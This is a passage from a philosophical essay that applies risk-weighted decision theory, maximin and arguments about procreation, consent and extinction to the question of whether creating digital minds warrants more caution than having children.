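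A simpler trade does count against a special function for digital minds. Suppose the person is already committed to creating the original emulation, with outcomes of +20 and −100, and someone offers to let her create the biological person instead for a fee of 10 units. She values the emulation at −2.8 and the biological person, after the fee, at −2, so she pays. She is then 10 units worse off on every ticket than if she had kept the emulation. Planning ahead, as Buchak advises, can't help her, since there is only one trade and she knows everything relevant before she agrees. Someone who used the squared function for both beings would pay nothing to switch.

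### How people's attitudes vary

People seem to treat risk differently in different parts of their lives. The psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz (2002) developed a 40-item questionnaire that covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. They asked several hundred American undergraduates how likely they would be to, for example, bet a day's income at the horse races. Few were consistently cautious or consistently bold, and a student's answers in one domain poorly predicted her answers in another.

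But when Weber and her colleagues also asked how risky and how beneficial the activities seemed, the differences between domains mostly reflected those perceptions. The students' willingness to take a risk of a given perceived size varied much less. This fits people applying one rule to different facts at least as well as it fits people changing their rule. For example, someone may bet on horses but avoid skydiving because she thinks skydiving is more dangerous.

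Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum (2011) studied about 700 American households that had chosen deductibles for both car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays, and choosing a lower one means paying a higher premium. The economists used each household's predicted claim rates to calculate how risk-averse it would have to be to make each choice. They rejected the hypothesis that households had the same attitude to risk in both contexts, and many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The calculation assumes that households maximise expected utility and know their claim rates. A family that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe would look more risk-averse about its home than about its car even if its attitude to risk were the same for both.

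Liran Einav and colleagues (2012) used a less demanding test, which didn't require everyone's choices to fit one exact function. They compared the choices of nearly 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa across five kinds of insurance and a retirement savings plan, and asked whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in the others. Choices in one kind of insurance helped predict choices in the others, but were much less useful for predicting how people invested their retirement savings. At most about 30% of the employees made choices that could be consistent across all six domains.

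These studies make it likely that people have some general tendency towards caution or boldness, but that it explains only part of what they do. They don't show that the variation is rational. Buchak defends the Allais pattern partly because many people keep it after hearing the argument against it, whereas they tend to treat intransitive preferences as a mistake. None of the three studies tested whether people would stand by their differing attitudes to risk in the same way. A household that learned it was paying far more to avoid a $500 loss at home than an equally likely $500 loss on its car might defend the difference, or it might change its policy. The studies also didn't involve creating a life, or any outcome nearly as bad as the terrible life in the running example.

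### Labels and features

The emulation case shows that a person who values the outcomes equally can't change her risk function just because of a label, such as "digital" or "biological". This doesn't refute Armendt, because G1 and G2 differ in how good and bad their outcomes are, so state-wise dominance doesn't require a person to weight their probabilities the same way.

Suppose a person uses r(p) = p unless the worst possible outcome is below −50, in which case she uses r(p) = p². This breaks Buchak's requirement of a single function, but it never leads her to value a gamble less because one of its outcomes has improved. An improvement can only move her from p² to the less cautious p. The rule also applies when she doesn't know which being the laboratory will create, because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is, whatever kind of being it happens to.

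Not every rule about stakes works this well. If she instead switched to the squared function whenever the gap between the best and worst outcomes exceeded 100, she would value a 90% chance of +19 and a 10% chance of −80 at +9.1. Raising the +19 to +21 would lower the value to about +1.8, so she would accept a loss to prevent an improvement. The rule based on the worst outcome is also awkward. It values a 90% chance of +20 and a 10% chance of −40 at +14, but adding a one-in-a-billion chance of −100 lowers the value to about +8.6. Gradually making the function stricter as the worst outcome gets worse would remove the sudden change at −50, but a very remote possibility could still have a large effect.

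Armendt suggests another general feature, the difference between gains and losses. Many people prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of $1,000, yet prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. No single risk function captures all the patterns of this kind that psychologists have observed. Armendt thinks it might be rational for a person's attitude to risk to depend on the starting point from which she measures gains and losses, although he doesn't defend every way of choosing that point. But if the starting point is not creating anyone, a terrible life is a loss of 100 for both the biological person and the emulation.

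Someone who wants a stricter rule for digital minds therefore has to name the feature that justifies it and apply the rule wherever that feature occurs. If her reason is that digital minds could exist in enormous numbers, the rule doesn't cover a laboratory that will create a single emulation and can't copy it. If her reason is that the worst outcome is below −50, the rule covers both the emulation and the biological person, and she must refuse to create either.

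## Would the same rule forbid ordinary risks and having children?

Anyone who adopts maximin because of digital minds is also committed to applying it to ordinary risks. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) illustrates the consequences in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of the philosopher John Rawls's book *A Theory of Justice*. Suppose a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job close to home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies there. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, she must stay, however unlikely the crash and however much she wants the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that a person who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

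Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, the principle that a disaster should influence a decision less as it becomes less likely. If the dull job is worth 0, the good job 10 and death −10,000, and the chance of a crash is one in ten million, then flying to the good job has an expected value of about 9.999. With the squared risk function, it is still worth about 9.998. So Harsanyi's objection counts against maximin but not against strong risk avoidance. Someone who uses the squared function, and so refuses the gamble in the running example, can still fly.

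Rawls answers this kind of objection by saying that he proposed maximin for people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing who they will be in it, not for people choosing jobs. He thought it suited only choices with certain special features, one of which is that the chooser has little idea of the probabilities. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thinks it does so only where expected utility would recommend something about as good. Someone who applies maximin to digital minds but not to the rest of her life could also give Rawls's answer, but she would have to show that creating a digital mind has the special features and that having a child lacks them.

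The selective maximiner has another possible answer, because Harsanyi's example depends on a simplification. He assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. In reality she could be hit by a bus there, so the worst outcome of either job is death, and maximin ranks them equally. Refusing to create a life is different, because it guarantees that this particular being will never suffer. The selective maximiner can therefore say that she uses maximin only where one option is completely safe for the being at risk, and that ordinary life offers no such option. This seems a good reason for treating driving differently from creating a digital mind, but it doesn't exempt having children, because a couple can also choose the completely safe option of not having a child.

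### Häyry's argument against having children

The philosopher Matti Häyry (2004), in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome*, built an argument on that option. It has four steps:

1. If people decide not to have a child, nobody comes into existence to be harmed or benefited. For possible future individuals, the value of this choice is zero.
2. If they have a child, the child's life may be good, neutral or bad, and a bad life is worth less than zero.
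3. It is irrational to choose a course of action that can realistically lead to the worst possible outcome.
4. Having children is therefore irrational.

Häyry supports the claim that a life can be worth less than zero by pointing out that many people believe they would have been better off unborn, and that some have sued their parents or doctors for "wrongful life". His argument requires only that a bad life be a realistic possibility, not that most lives are bad.

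Häyry found the logic in an argument for embryo selection, that it is irrational for prospective parents to allow a hereditary disease they could prevent by using genetic tests to choose between embryos. He replied, in effect, that people who reason this way should not stop at hereditary disease. He also made a separate moral objection, that causing avoidable suffering is wrong and every child suffers at some point. In practice, he proposed only that counsellors could tell people who are unsure about having children that, according to at least one philosopher, it would be all right not to.

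The word "realistically" makes the argument harder to assess. If it excludes a crash on a scheduled flight, Häyry avoids Harsanyi's objection. But then probability matters, and parents can reply that a terrible life is also too unlikely to count. Yet when Häyry makes the moral case, he says the probability doesn't necessarily matter, as long as the possibility is real.

In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*, Häyry (2022) looks back on the argument and describes the rule as minimising the probability of maximum harm, which is different from maximin. This rule also forbids having children, since childlessness brings no chance of a terrible life, but it is even harder to live by. Maximin would treat the two jobs as equal because either might end in death, while this rule would favour the job with the slightly smaller chance of death.

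### Replies to Häyry

Three critics soon answered him, each rejecting a different part of the argument. In *Why it is not strongly irrational to have children*, Holm (2004) objected to the rule itself. According to Häyry, Holm held that a person can rationally allow a small chance of the worst outcome, and that the argument works only if maximin is the sole criterion of rationality.

Rebecca Bennett agreed that having children is usually irrational, because people cannot predict what a child will bring to their lives, but denied that this makes it wrong. Love and dancing also have little rational justification. In her view, creating a child is in that child's interest if the child's life is likely to be worth living. This standard depends on the likely balance of good and bad rather than the worst case, and it would also allow creating a digital mind whose life was likely to be worth living.

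Sahin Aksoy denied that any life is worth less than zero. He argued that existence is the precondition of everything good, and that every life is worth living if the only alternative is not to exist. If he is right, the terrible life in the running example cannot be worth −100, and even maximin gives no reason to refuse. But existence is just as much a precondition for a digital mind, so anyone who uses Aksoy's argument to defend having children would have to defend creating digital minds too.

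Simonstein, who joined the exchange from Israel, raised a more social issue, and Häyry later cited that contribution as an example of earlier feminist work that saw antinatalist suggestions as liberating in particular contexts. Women under pressure to have children may welcome Häyry's advice, whether or not they accept maximin.

Häyry (2005) made his conclusion conditional in his reply, *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited*. He argued that having children is irrational if it is irrational to deliberately allow the worst outcome, if it makes sense to compare only life and non-existence as the possible person would experience them, and if some people would prefer non-existence. The argument is hard to object to in this form, but it no longer gives anyone who rejects the first condition (maximin) a reason to change their mind.

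The philosopher Erik Magnusson revived the objection from everyday risks in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (2022). He argues that if we must avoid every action that could end in disaster, we should also give up driving, flying, invasive medical procedures and even intimate relationships. We accept these because they bring benefits and the chance of disaster is low enough. Magnusson thinks the same reasoning permits most people to have children, though perhaps not those whose child would be born into hopeless poverty or would probably have a condition incompatible with a minimally decent life.

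Häyry has since become more permissive. In *Children into this world?* (2022), he reports that colleagues found his attitude to risk ridiculously timid, and he allows that they may be right. In *If You Must Give Them a Gift, Then Give Them the Gift of Nonexistence* (2024), he calls his original argument "perhaps" too categorical. He describes an heirloom, a sealed box that probably contains jewellery but may contain explosives, and asks whether its owner should give it to a stranger who cannot help but open it. He had meant the example to show what is wrong with the "gift" of life, but he now admits that giving the box away could be rational if the stranger were in dire need.

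His advice to worried would-be parents now depends on their own values. They can have the child if they don't reasonably expect its life to be very bad, or if they think the risk is worth taking. He himself would still refuse at the slightest chance of creating someone who would rather not experience life, but he doesn't want to impose this caution on others. A selective maximiner could likewise call her refusal to build a digital mind a personal attitude to risk. But that wouldn't give her grounds to object when other people build one, and she would still have to explain why she doesn't apply the same attitude to having a child.

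### Three ways out

She could accept the conclusion about children, as Vance does. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, Häyry (2024) defends ending reproduction for at least humans and factory animals, though he holds that human extinction must be voluntary. He also asks whether a policy of no births should extend to machine consciousness. Accepting the conclusion would make her consistent, but she would no longer hold the selective position.

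She could instead adopt a milder rule than maximin. With the squared function, she could fly and marry and still refuse the gamble in the running example. But she would also have to refuse it for the child unless the child's chance of a terrible life were below about 8.7%, and she would have to accept a digital mind with the same outcomes if its chance were below that figure. The mere possibility of a terrible digital life would no longer be enough reason to refuse.

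Or she could keep maximin for digital minds and name a relevant difference between them and children. Many obvious differences won't help. Even if terrible lives are rarer among children, maximin still applies equally to both, because it doesn't depend on how rare such lives are. She needs either a difference in the worst outcomes themselves or a reason to use another rule for children.

### What makes children different?

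Defenders of having children usually mention our long experience of human lives, parents' interests, the care families give, and society's need for new members. Anyone who uses one of these to distinguish having children from creating digital minds also has to accept what it implies for breeding animals for human use, selecting embryos, and creating brain emulations, which someone may one day do.

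Experience is probably the best reason to treat having children differently from creating digital minds. Magnusson notes that parents can draw on the average quality of life in their society, the risks of living there, and their own ability to reduce those risks. Nobody has a comparable record for digital minds. But experience only affects the probability of a terrible life, or how far we can trust an estimate of it, and maximin ignores probabilities. If anything, maximin counts more strongly against having children, because we know from human history that terrible lives occur, while a terrible digital life is still a conjecture.

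Even under a rule that counts probabilities, a long record of similar lives supports creating more only if those lives went well. Farmers know very well how life goes for a hen in a small cage, and that knowledge is the case against caging her. Children whose parents selected them as embryos are human, so most of what we know about human lives applies to them. An emulation falls in between. We might know how the original person's life had gone, but not how life would go for that mind on a computer that someone else owned. If the first thousand emulations did well, experience would begin to favour creating more.

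Embryo selection also shows how little reason maximin gives for taking precautions. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, whose defence of the practice Häyry summarises, thinks parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, which is reasoning about expected value. Under maximin, a test that only made a terrible life less likely would be pointless, because even the healthiest embryo could grow into someone whose life goes terribly. Safeguards that cut the chance of digital torment from 20% to one in a million would be pointless under maximin for the same reason.

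The running example counts only the created being, but the parents' interests also affect the value of creating a life. Suppose that having a child is worth 10 units to the parents however the child's life goes. This is a generous assumption, since parents of a child in torment suffer too. Under the squared function, the value of the gamble rises from −2.8 to +7.2, so the parents would go ahead. Under maximin, the worst outcome rises only from −100 to −90, which still rules out having the child unless the parents would gain more than 100 units even if the child's life were terrible.

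But if parents' interests count, so do other people's. Häyry observes that most reasons people give for having children, such as the wishes of God, society or their relatives, have little to do with the child. A company may want a digital mind for profit, and a childless man may want a digital daughter. Meat-eaters have an interest in the creation of farm animals, and couples who select embryos want a healthy child. A dying woman might want an emulation of herself as much as any couple wants a baby. The strength of these interests varies, but it doesn't depend on whether the created being is digital. Häyry also doubts that such interests can justify a bad life. He thinks "But think of all the joy you brought us" is no proper response to someone who says that life isn't worth living.

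A defender of parents could make the stronger claim that people may pursue what matters most to them even when an impartial judge would advise against it. This would be a different rule, since it would let parents take a gamble that others may not. But if the permission is to raise a family, it should also cover someone who raises an emulated child at home. It would not cover a factory farm or a laboratory that creates an emulation out of curiosity.

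There may be legal reasons to treat births differently. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, an article on tests that estimate disease risk from many genetic variants, notes that reproductive choices are largely private, so the usual question in liberal democracies is whether the state must interfere to prevent harm to others. For couples already having IVF and genetic testing, the article considers only the risk added by using the score. A ban on having children would intrude on people's bodies and families in a way that a ban on building conscious machines need not. Someone could therefore consistently support only the ban on machines while thinking both kinds of creation equally risky, but this legal position wouldn't show that having a child is morally better.

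Family care reduces the chance of a terrible life and may make a bad one less severe. A crying baby usually has an adult nearby who will help. Woolfe worries that people would find it harder to empathise with a sentient program, especially one that shows no outward sign of distress. Woolfe suggests allowing only a few responsible "parents" to create such programs, giving the programs legal rights, and designing them to show their feelings through human-like behaviour. If these remedies worked, much of the difference between children and sentient programs would disappear. An emulation might even have the original person's family to look after it. Most farm animals have no such protector, so anyone who uses family care to justify treating children and digital minds differently should also object to much of animal farming. Children born after embryo selection normally have parents to care for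 them, but some other children don't, and Magnusson accepts that a lack of adequate parental care makes having a child harder to justify.

The value of not creating anyone depends partly on society's need for new members. If everyone stopped having children, the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it. The worst outcome of childlessness would then be far below 0, and if it were bad enough, even maximin would favour having children. But this argument assumes that everyone stops at once, whereas one couple's decision hardly affects the outcome. Society's need also supports only enough births to meet it.

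Children and digital minds may differ in whether society can meet its needs without creating new beings that have experiences. Machines without experiences might do the work society needs equally well, unless the necessary intelligence somehow brings experience with it, but nobody can raise a child who has no experiences. Farm animals resemble the machines in this respect, since people can get most of their food in other ways. Embryo selection isn't necessary either, because unselected children also become members of society. But a shrinking society might want new citizens with friendships and opinions of their own, and emulations could then meet the same need as children.

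Apart from the permission to raise a family, these differences change the probabilities or the values but not the rule. Someone who relies on experience or family care to exempt children has in effect given up maximin. She may still have a good case against creating digital minds, but it will depend on how likely and how severe their suffering would be.

### Woolfe's question

Woolfe asks why sentient AI should call for an antinatalist approach when human lives do not. Part of Woolfe's answer is that people already treat animals terribly despite knowing that they suffer, and might treat digital minds worse. Someone might torture a program by clicking a mouse, or make a few seconds feel like months to it, and copying the program could multiply the victims. Woolfe sees only a difference of degree between the two cases and leaves open how much risk and suffering is too much.

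Woolfe also cites two principles from Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under these principles, if two beings have the same functions and conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence gives one a higher moral status. A defender of the selective position who accepts this can still argue that a digital mind is more likely to be tormented, or that its torment could be worse, but not that a child's torment matters less because the child is biological.

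The answer to Woolfe's question about the amount of risk then depends on the decision rule and on how bad the terrible life could be. If the good life stays at +20 and not creating at 0, a person refuses when the chance of the terrible life is above these figures:

| Value of the terrible life | Expected value | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 16.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| −200 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 0% |
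| −1,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Suppose a good life is worth +20. A child has a 1% chance of a bad life worth −100, while a digital mind has a 3% chance of one worth −1,000, because its owner could make a bad life ten times worse. The expected value is +18.8 for the child and −10.6 for the digital mind. If those figures are right, expected value alone allows having the child and rules out creating the digital mind.

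Some arguments against creating digital minds could also apply to having children. Woolfe quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a global moratorium on research that aims at or risks creating artificial consciousness. Metzinger argues that biological evolution has already produced an "expanding ocean of suffering" and that we shouldn't add to it before we understand what is going on. But a human birth may add to it too, so anyone who uses this argument still needs a reason to exempt children.

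Differences of degree can also favour the digital mind. Suppose a couple know that their child would have a 20% chance of a terrible life because of an inherited condition, while a well-protected emulation would have only a 2% chance. If a good life is valued at +20 and a terrible one at −100, as before, the child's expected value is −4 and the emulation's is +17.6. Someone who opposes digital minds only because of the risk of suffering should then oppose creating the child and allow the emulation.

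## Does deciding for someone else call for more caution?

Many people think we may be bold when we take risks for ourselves but must be careful when we take them for others. Someone who leaves a safe job for a start-up mainly risks her own future, while someone who creates a life risks the future of another being, who has no say. This difference might explain why a person who is willing to fly and change careers would refuse to create a digital mind.

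### Buchak's two principles

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule of this kind, the Risk Principle. Under this principle, when we decide for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

Mogensen retells an example that Buchak uses to support the principle. An acquaintance has an injury that could be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if he has pulled a muscle. Buchak thinks that if we don't know his attitude to risk, we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

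Buchak's reason for caution is that we should take only risks that the person we're deciding for could not reasonably reject. She admits that she doesn't know why people can fault us for too much risk but not for too much caution, though she thinks ordinary practice supports the difference. A carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. No such default applies to tastes. If we don't know whether a friend prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, we can just guess.

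Buchak's Future Risk-Avoidance Principle extends this caution to decisions that mainly affect a large group of future people. In her climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of −10,000 and a 95% chance of +500, while limiting emissions gives them a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, −25 against −100, so an expected-value maximiser allows them. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, limiting emissions is better, with a risk-weighted value of about −248 against −764. Since we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak thinks we must choose as if they were this cautious. Present people may prefer to take the chance, but future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake.

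Neither principle supports maximin, which Buchak considers unreasonable.

### Bold for herself, careful for others

The Risk Principle seems to conflict with Buchak's requirement that each person have a single risk function. Mogensen notes that Buchak adopted this requirement tentatively, and that her later principles seem to presuppose that people may use a different function when they choose for others. We can reconcile the two by treating the Risk Principle as a moral constraint. Each person still has a single attitude to risk of her own, but must set it aside when someone else bears the risk.

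A person with r(p) = p could then take the start-up job, which has a slightly higher expected value than her safe one, and still refuse to create the life in the running example. With the power function at Buchak's limit, that life is worth about −8.6. This combination isn't ad hoc, because the extra caution applies whenever she decides for someone else. It also covers some ordinary risks, since drivers endanger pedestrians. But the risk to each pedestrian is small, and most pedestrians accept similar risks when they travel by car themselves.

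However, the principle also applies to having a child, because nobody knows what attitude to risk a child will have before it exists, just as with a new digital mind. If both have the prospects in the running example, the principle counts equally against creating either.

Parents might reply that they know roughly how people feel about risk, whereas a digital mind could have any attitude to it. Buchak allows that reliable information about a group might justify taking a risk on behalf of one of its members, though she isn't sure. But people differ widely, and she has also argued that a majority's willingness to take a risk isn't enough if a sizeable minority would refuse. Choosing for an emulation might be easier than choosing for a child. If the original person was a known risk-taker, the builder would have good evidence about the emulation's attitude before creating it.

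Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, thinks Buchak's default is too strict because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person affected would reject it. He prefers to combine the attitudes the person might have, giving the cautious ones extra weight. His example is a climber leading a roped group of eight. If she goes on and falls, everyone will be badly hurt. Five would continue and three would turn back, but Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He limits this extra caution to choices that could harm someone. When he chooses a holiday for himself and a cautious friend, he may pick a city that could be good or wonderful over one sure to be very good.

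Pettigrew suggests using a weighted average of the possible risk functions. Suppose a child is equally likely to have r(p) = p or r(p) = p². With equal weights, the average for a 90% chance is 0.855, so the life in the running example is worth +2.6. The parents should refuse only if the more cautious function, r(p) = p², gets more than about 74% of the weight. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight caution deserves, so his proposal doesn't settle whether they should refuse. It could justify a somewhat stricter rule for a digital mind whose attitude to risk was completely unknown, but not for an emulation of someone we knew well.

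### The lack of consent

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) argues for caution on the different ground that nobody can consent to being created. She thinks a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse, but that we may not injure someone without his consent merely to make him better off. In her example, a rich man who cannot contact the people of a nearby island drops gold on them from a plane, and some of it breaks an islander's arm. Shiffrin thinks the islander has a complaint even if the gold benefits him more than the injury harms him.

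Shiffrin thinks that creating someone is more like dropping the gold than like the rescue. Nobody suffers from not being created, so creation doesn't save anyone from harm. It brings benefits, but it also imposes pain and eventually death on someone who never agreed to them. She concludes that having children is more morally troubling than people usually assume, but not that it is always wrong, and she uses the argument to defend wrongful-life lawsuits.

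Unlike Häyry's argument against having children, Shiffrin's doesn't depend on the worst case. Even the good life in the running example would include some harm that nobody had agreed to. Parents may answer that their child would probably consent, since most people are glad to be alive, but Shiffrin objects that such hypothetical consent isn't based on anything about the particular child. The same goes for a digital mind, which also cannot consent before it exists.

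Part of her worry is that people cannot escape life's burdens without great harm. A builder could give a digital mind a painless way to stop running whenever it wished, which no parent can give a child. But an owner could also prevent it from stopping. The consent argument might therefore be weaker or stronger for a digital mind than for a child, depending on who controls the digital mind.

### Pettigrew's extinction argument

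If we must be cautious for every being whose attitude to risk we don't know, we must also be cautious for everyone who will live if humanity survives. Pettigrew argues that such caution could favour human extinction. He imagines a donor who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures the value of each as total human pleasure minus total human pain, where one unit is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

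| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Each charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. Under expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one, because it is a hundred times as likely. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore gains about a billion units.

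With r(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Making survival more likely then does more harm than good, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew gets this ranking for power functions with exponents of 1.5 or more, though on his figures it already holds at about 1.41.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the Risk Principle to oppose digital minds. Someone with r(p) = p^1.5 would still create the life in the running example, and would refuse only with an exponent above about 1.73. So anyone whose power function is cautious enough to rule out the digital mind would also favour the Quiet End Foundation in Pettigrew's model.

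She can dispute his figures. Art and science could reverse the ranking if they add value to the happy future beyond the pleasure people take in them, but with r(p) = p^1.5 they would have to more than double that future's value. The charities might also spend some of the money on improving whatever future occurs. That could reverse the ranking for a mildly cautious donor, but with the squared function the improvement would have to be dramatic. Counting artificial intelligences and simulated minds doesn't help her, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one. Pettigrew thinks that if they won't exist in significant numbers before an early extinction, including them strengthens the case for extinction.

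Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions instead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, deny that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also raise a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people will exist. Someone who exists only because of a choice can hardly say that a different choice would have made her better off. They conclude that we shouldn't hasten extinction even if strong risk aversion is justified. But if we don't need to consider others' attitudes to risk, Buchak's principle gives no reason to refuse to create digital minds either.

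### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen asks how the Risk Principle should work when a choice affects several people. Suppose that Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and both have the squared risk function. We can leave things as they are, or flip a coin to decide who gets 11 and who gets 0.

We could first add up the welfare in each outcome and then allow for risk. The total is 10 if we do nothing and 11 if we flip the coin, however it lands, so there is no risk to the total and we should flip. Or we could first work out what the gamble is worth to each person and then add up the results. The flip is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each person, or 5.5 in total, which is less than 10, so we should do nothing. Under expected value, both orders give the same answer.

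Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires the second order, since both Afryea and Beom-seok would rather we didn't flip the coin. Pettigrew's extinction argument uses the first order. But someone who cares only about total welfare cannot use the second order, because the coin flip is certain to produce a higher total.

One could object that 5 and 5 is a better outcome than 11 and 0 because it is fairer. Mogensen avoids this objection in the published version of his paper with a case built from the Allais lotteries, drawing on Jacob Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020). Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer one gamble to another, but whichever ticket is drawn, the two gambles give either the same result or the same prizes with the winners swapped. If it doesn't matter who gets which prize, the outcomes are equally good, so only respect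 for the two people could be a reason to choose the gamble they prefer.

Mogensen also discusses a reply from Pettigrew, who thinks we must justify our risk function to the people affected, but not the choice itself. Mogensen answers that if we knowingly override what both people want for themselves, telling them we used their risk function is a poor defence. This seems right, at least if we consulted their attitudes out of respect.

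The order matters for digital minds too. Suppose a laboratory creates 100 minds and draws lots so that exactly ten have terrible lives and 90 have good ones. The total is certain to be +800, so if we add first, even a very risk-avoidant person should approve. But with the squared function, the gamble is worth −2.8 to each mind, so if we consider each mind first, she should refuse. The same conflict would arise if 100 children drew the same lots. The two orders would give the same answer if all the minds were copies that shared one fate.

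Mogensen's other objection is that the second order doesn't work when our choice determines who exists. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know her welfare in every outcome, and he thinks a person has no welfare in an outcome where she doesn't exist. Some philosophers set her welfare at 0 in that outcome, but Mogensen finds this as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature.

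He considers a way round the problem. For each group of people who might exist, we add up what the gamble is worth to its members, given that the group exists. We then treat the groups themselves as outcomes and apply the risk function again. An example that he owes to Tim L. Williamson shows what goes wrong. Three states are equally likely, and everyone has the squared risk function. The table shows the welfare of Afryea, Beom-seok and a third person, Csaba, under two gambles, G and H:

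| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea, under G or H | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, under G or H | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under G | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist |
| Csaba, under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3, yet the method values H less. Under G, a different group exists in each state, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.7. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method merges those states. Given that this group exists, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25. The group is therefore worth 5.25, and H is worth about 4.6.

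We could apply the principle only to people who will exist whatever happens. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes the principle largely irrelevant to the long-run future. For the same reason, the principle couldn't protect a child or a digital mind that we might decide not to create. Pettigrew offers a more limited rule for uncertainty about who will exist: if we would reject a risk for each possible population, we should also reject it when we don't know which one will exist. This seems sensible, but it doesn't explain how to compare a life with no life, and it treats parents who don't know which child they will have the same as builders who don't know which mind will result.

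### Choosing a mind's attitude to risk

A designer might be able to choose a digital mind's attitude to risk. The following reasoning, which applies Buchak's principle to that possibility, is the author's own.

Suppose the designer gives the mind the risk-inclined function r(p) = √p. By that function, the gamble in the running example is worth about +13.8. The designer knows the mind's attitude, so the Risk Principle seems to allow creating it. If she gave the mind r(p) = p² instead, the gamble would be worth −2.8 and she would have to refuse to create it. But the chance of a terrible life and the suffering in it are the same in both cases.

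This makes permission too easy to get. A surgeon cannot justify a dangerous operation by giving the patient a drug that makes her reckless and then asking for her consent. The comparison is imperfect, because the drug changes the patient's existing attitude to risk and the digital mind had no earlier attitude to change. But the designer has to choose the attitude before there is a mind to defer to. If that choice is a decision on the mind's behalf, the designer should use Buchak's cautious default for the whole project. At Buchak's limit, the life is then worth −8.6, whichever attitude the designer builds in.

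A bold temperament could also make a bad outcome less bad. If a mind that didn't dread danger suffered less, the terrible life might be worth −60 rather than −100. With everything else the same, even the default would then allow creating it, at a value of about +0.9. But this changes the value of the outcome, and it would count just as much for a child. Parents also influence their children's attitudes to risk, though less completely, and they couldn't justify a reckless decision to have a child by planning to raise one who is comfortable with risk.

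## Can deep uncertainty justify a stricter rule for digital minds?

In the running example, a digital mind has a 10% chance of a terrible life, but nobody knows enough to be that precise. A couple who want a child can look at how other people's lives have gone. Someone who wants to build a digital mind might think that 5% and 30% are both defensible, and that nothing she knows favours a particular figure in between. This is deep uncertainty, where the evidence does not support any single probability for the outcomes. If deep uncertainty calls for more caution than a known risk does, a person could treat children and digital minds differently without basing the difference on what either is made of.

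The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) devised a choice that separates deep uncertainty from ordinary risk. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

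Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. They know that bet 1 has a one-third chance of winning and bet 4 a two-thirds chance, while the chances for bets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown mix. No single probability for black fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means treating black as less likely than red, but preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means treating black as more likely than red, since yellow pays the same in bets 3 and 4.

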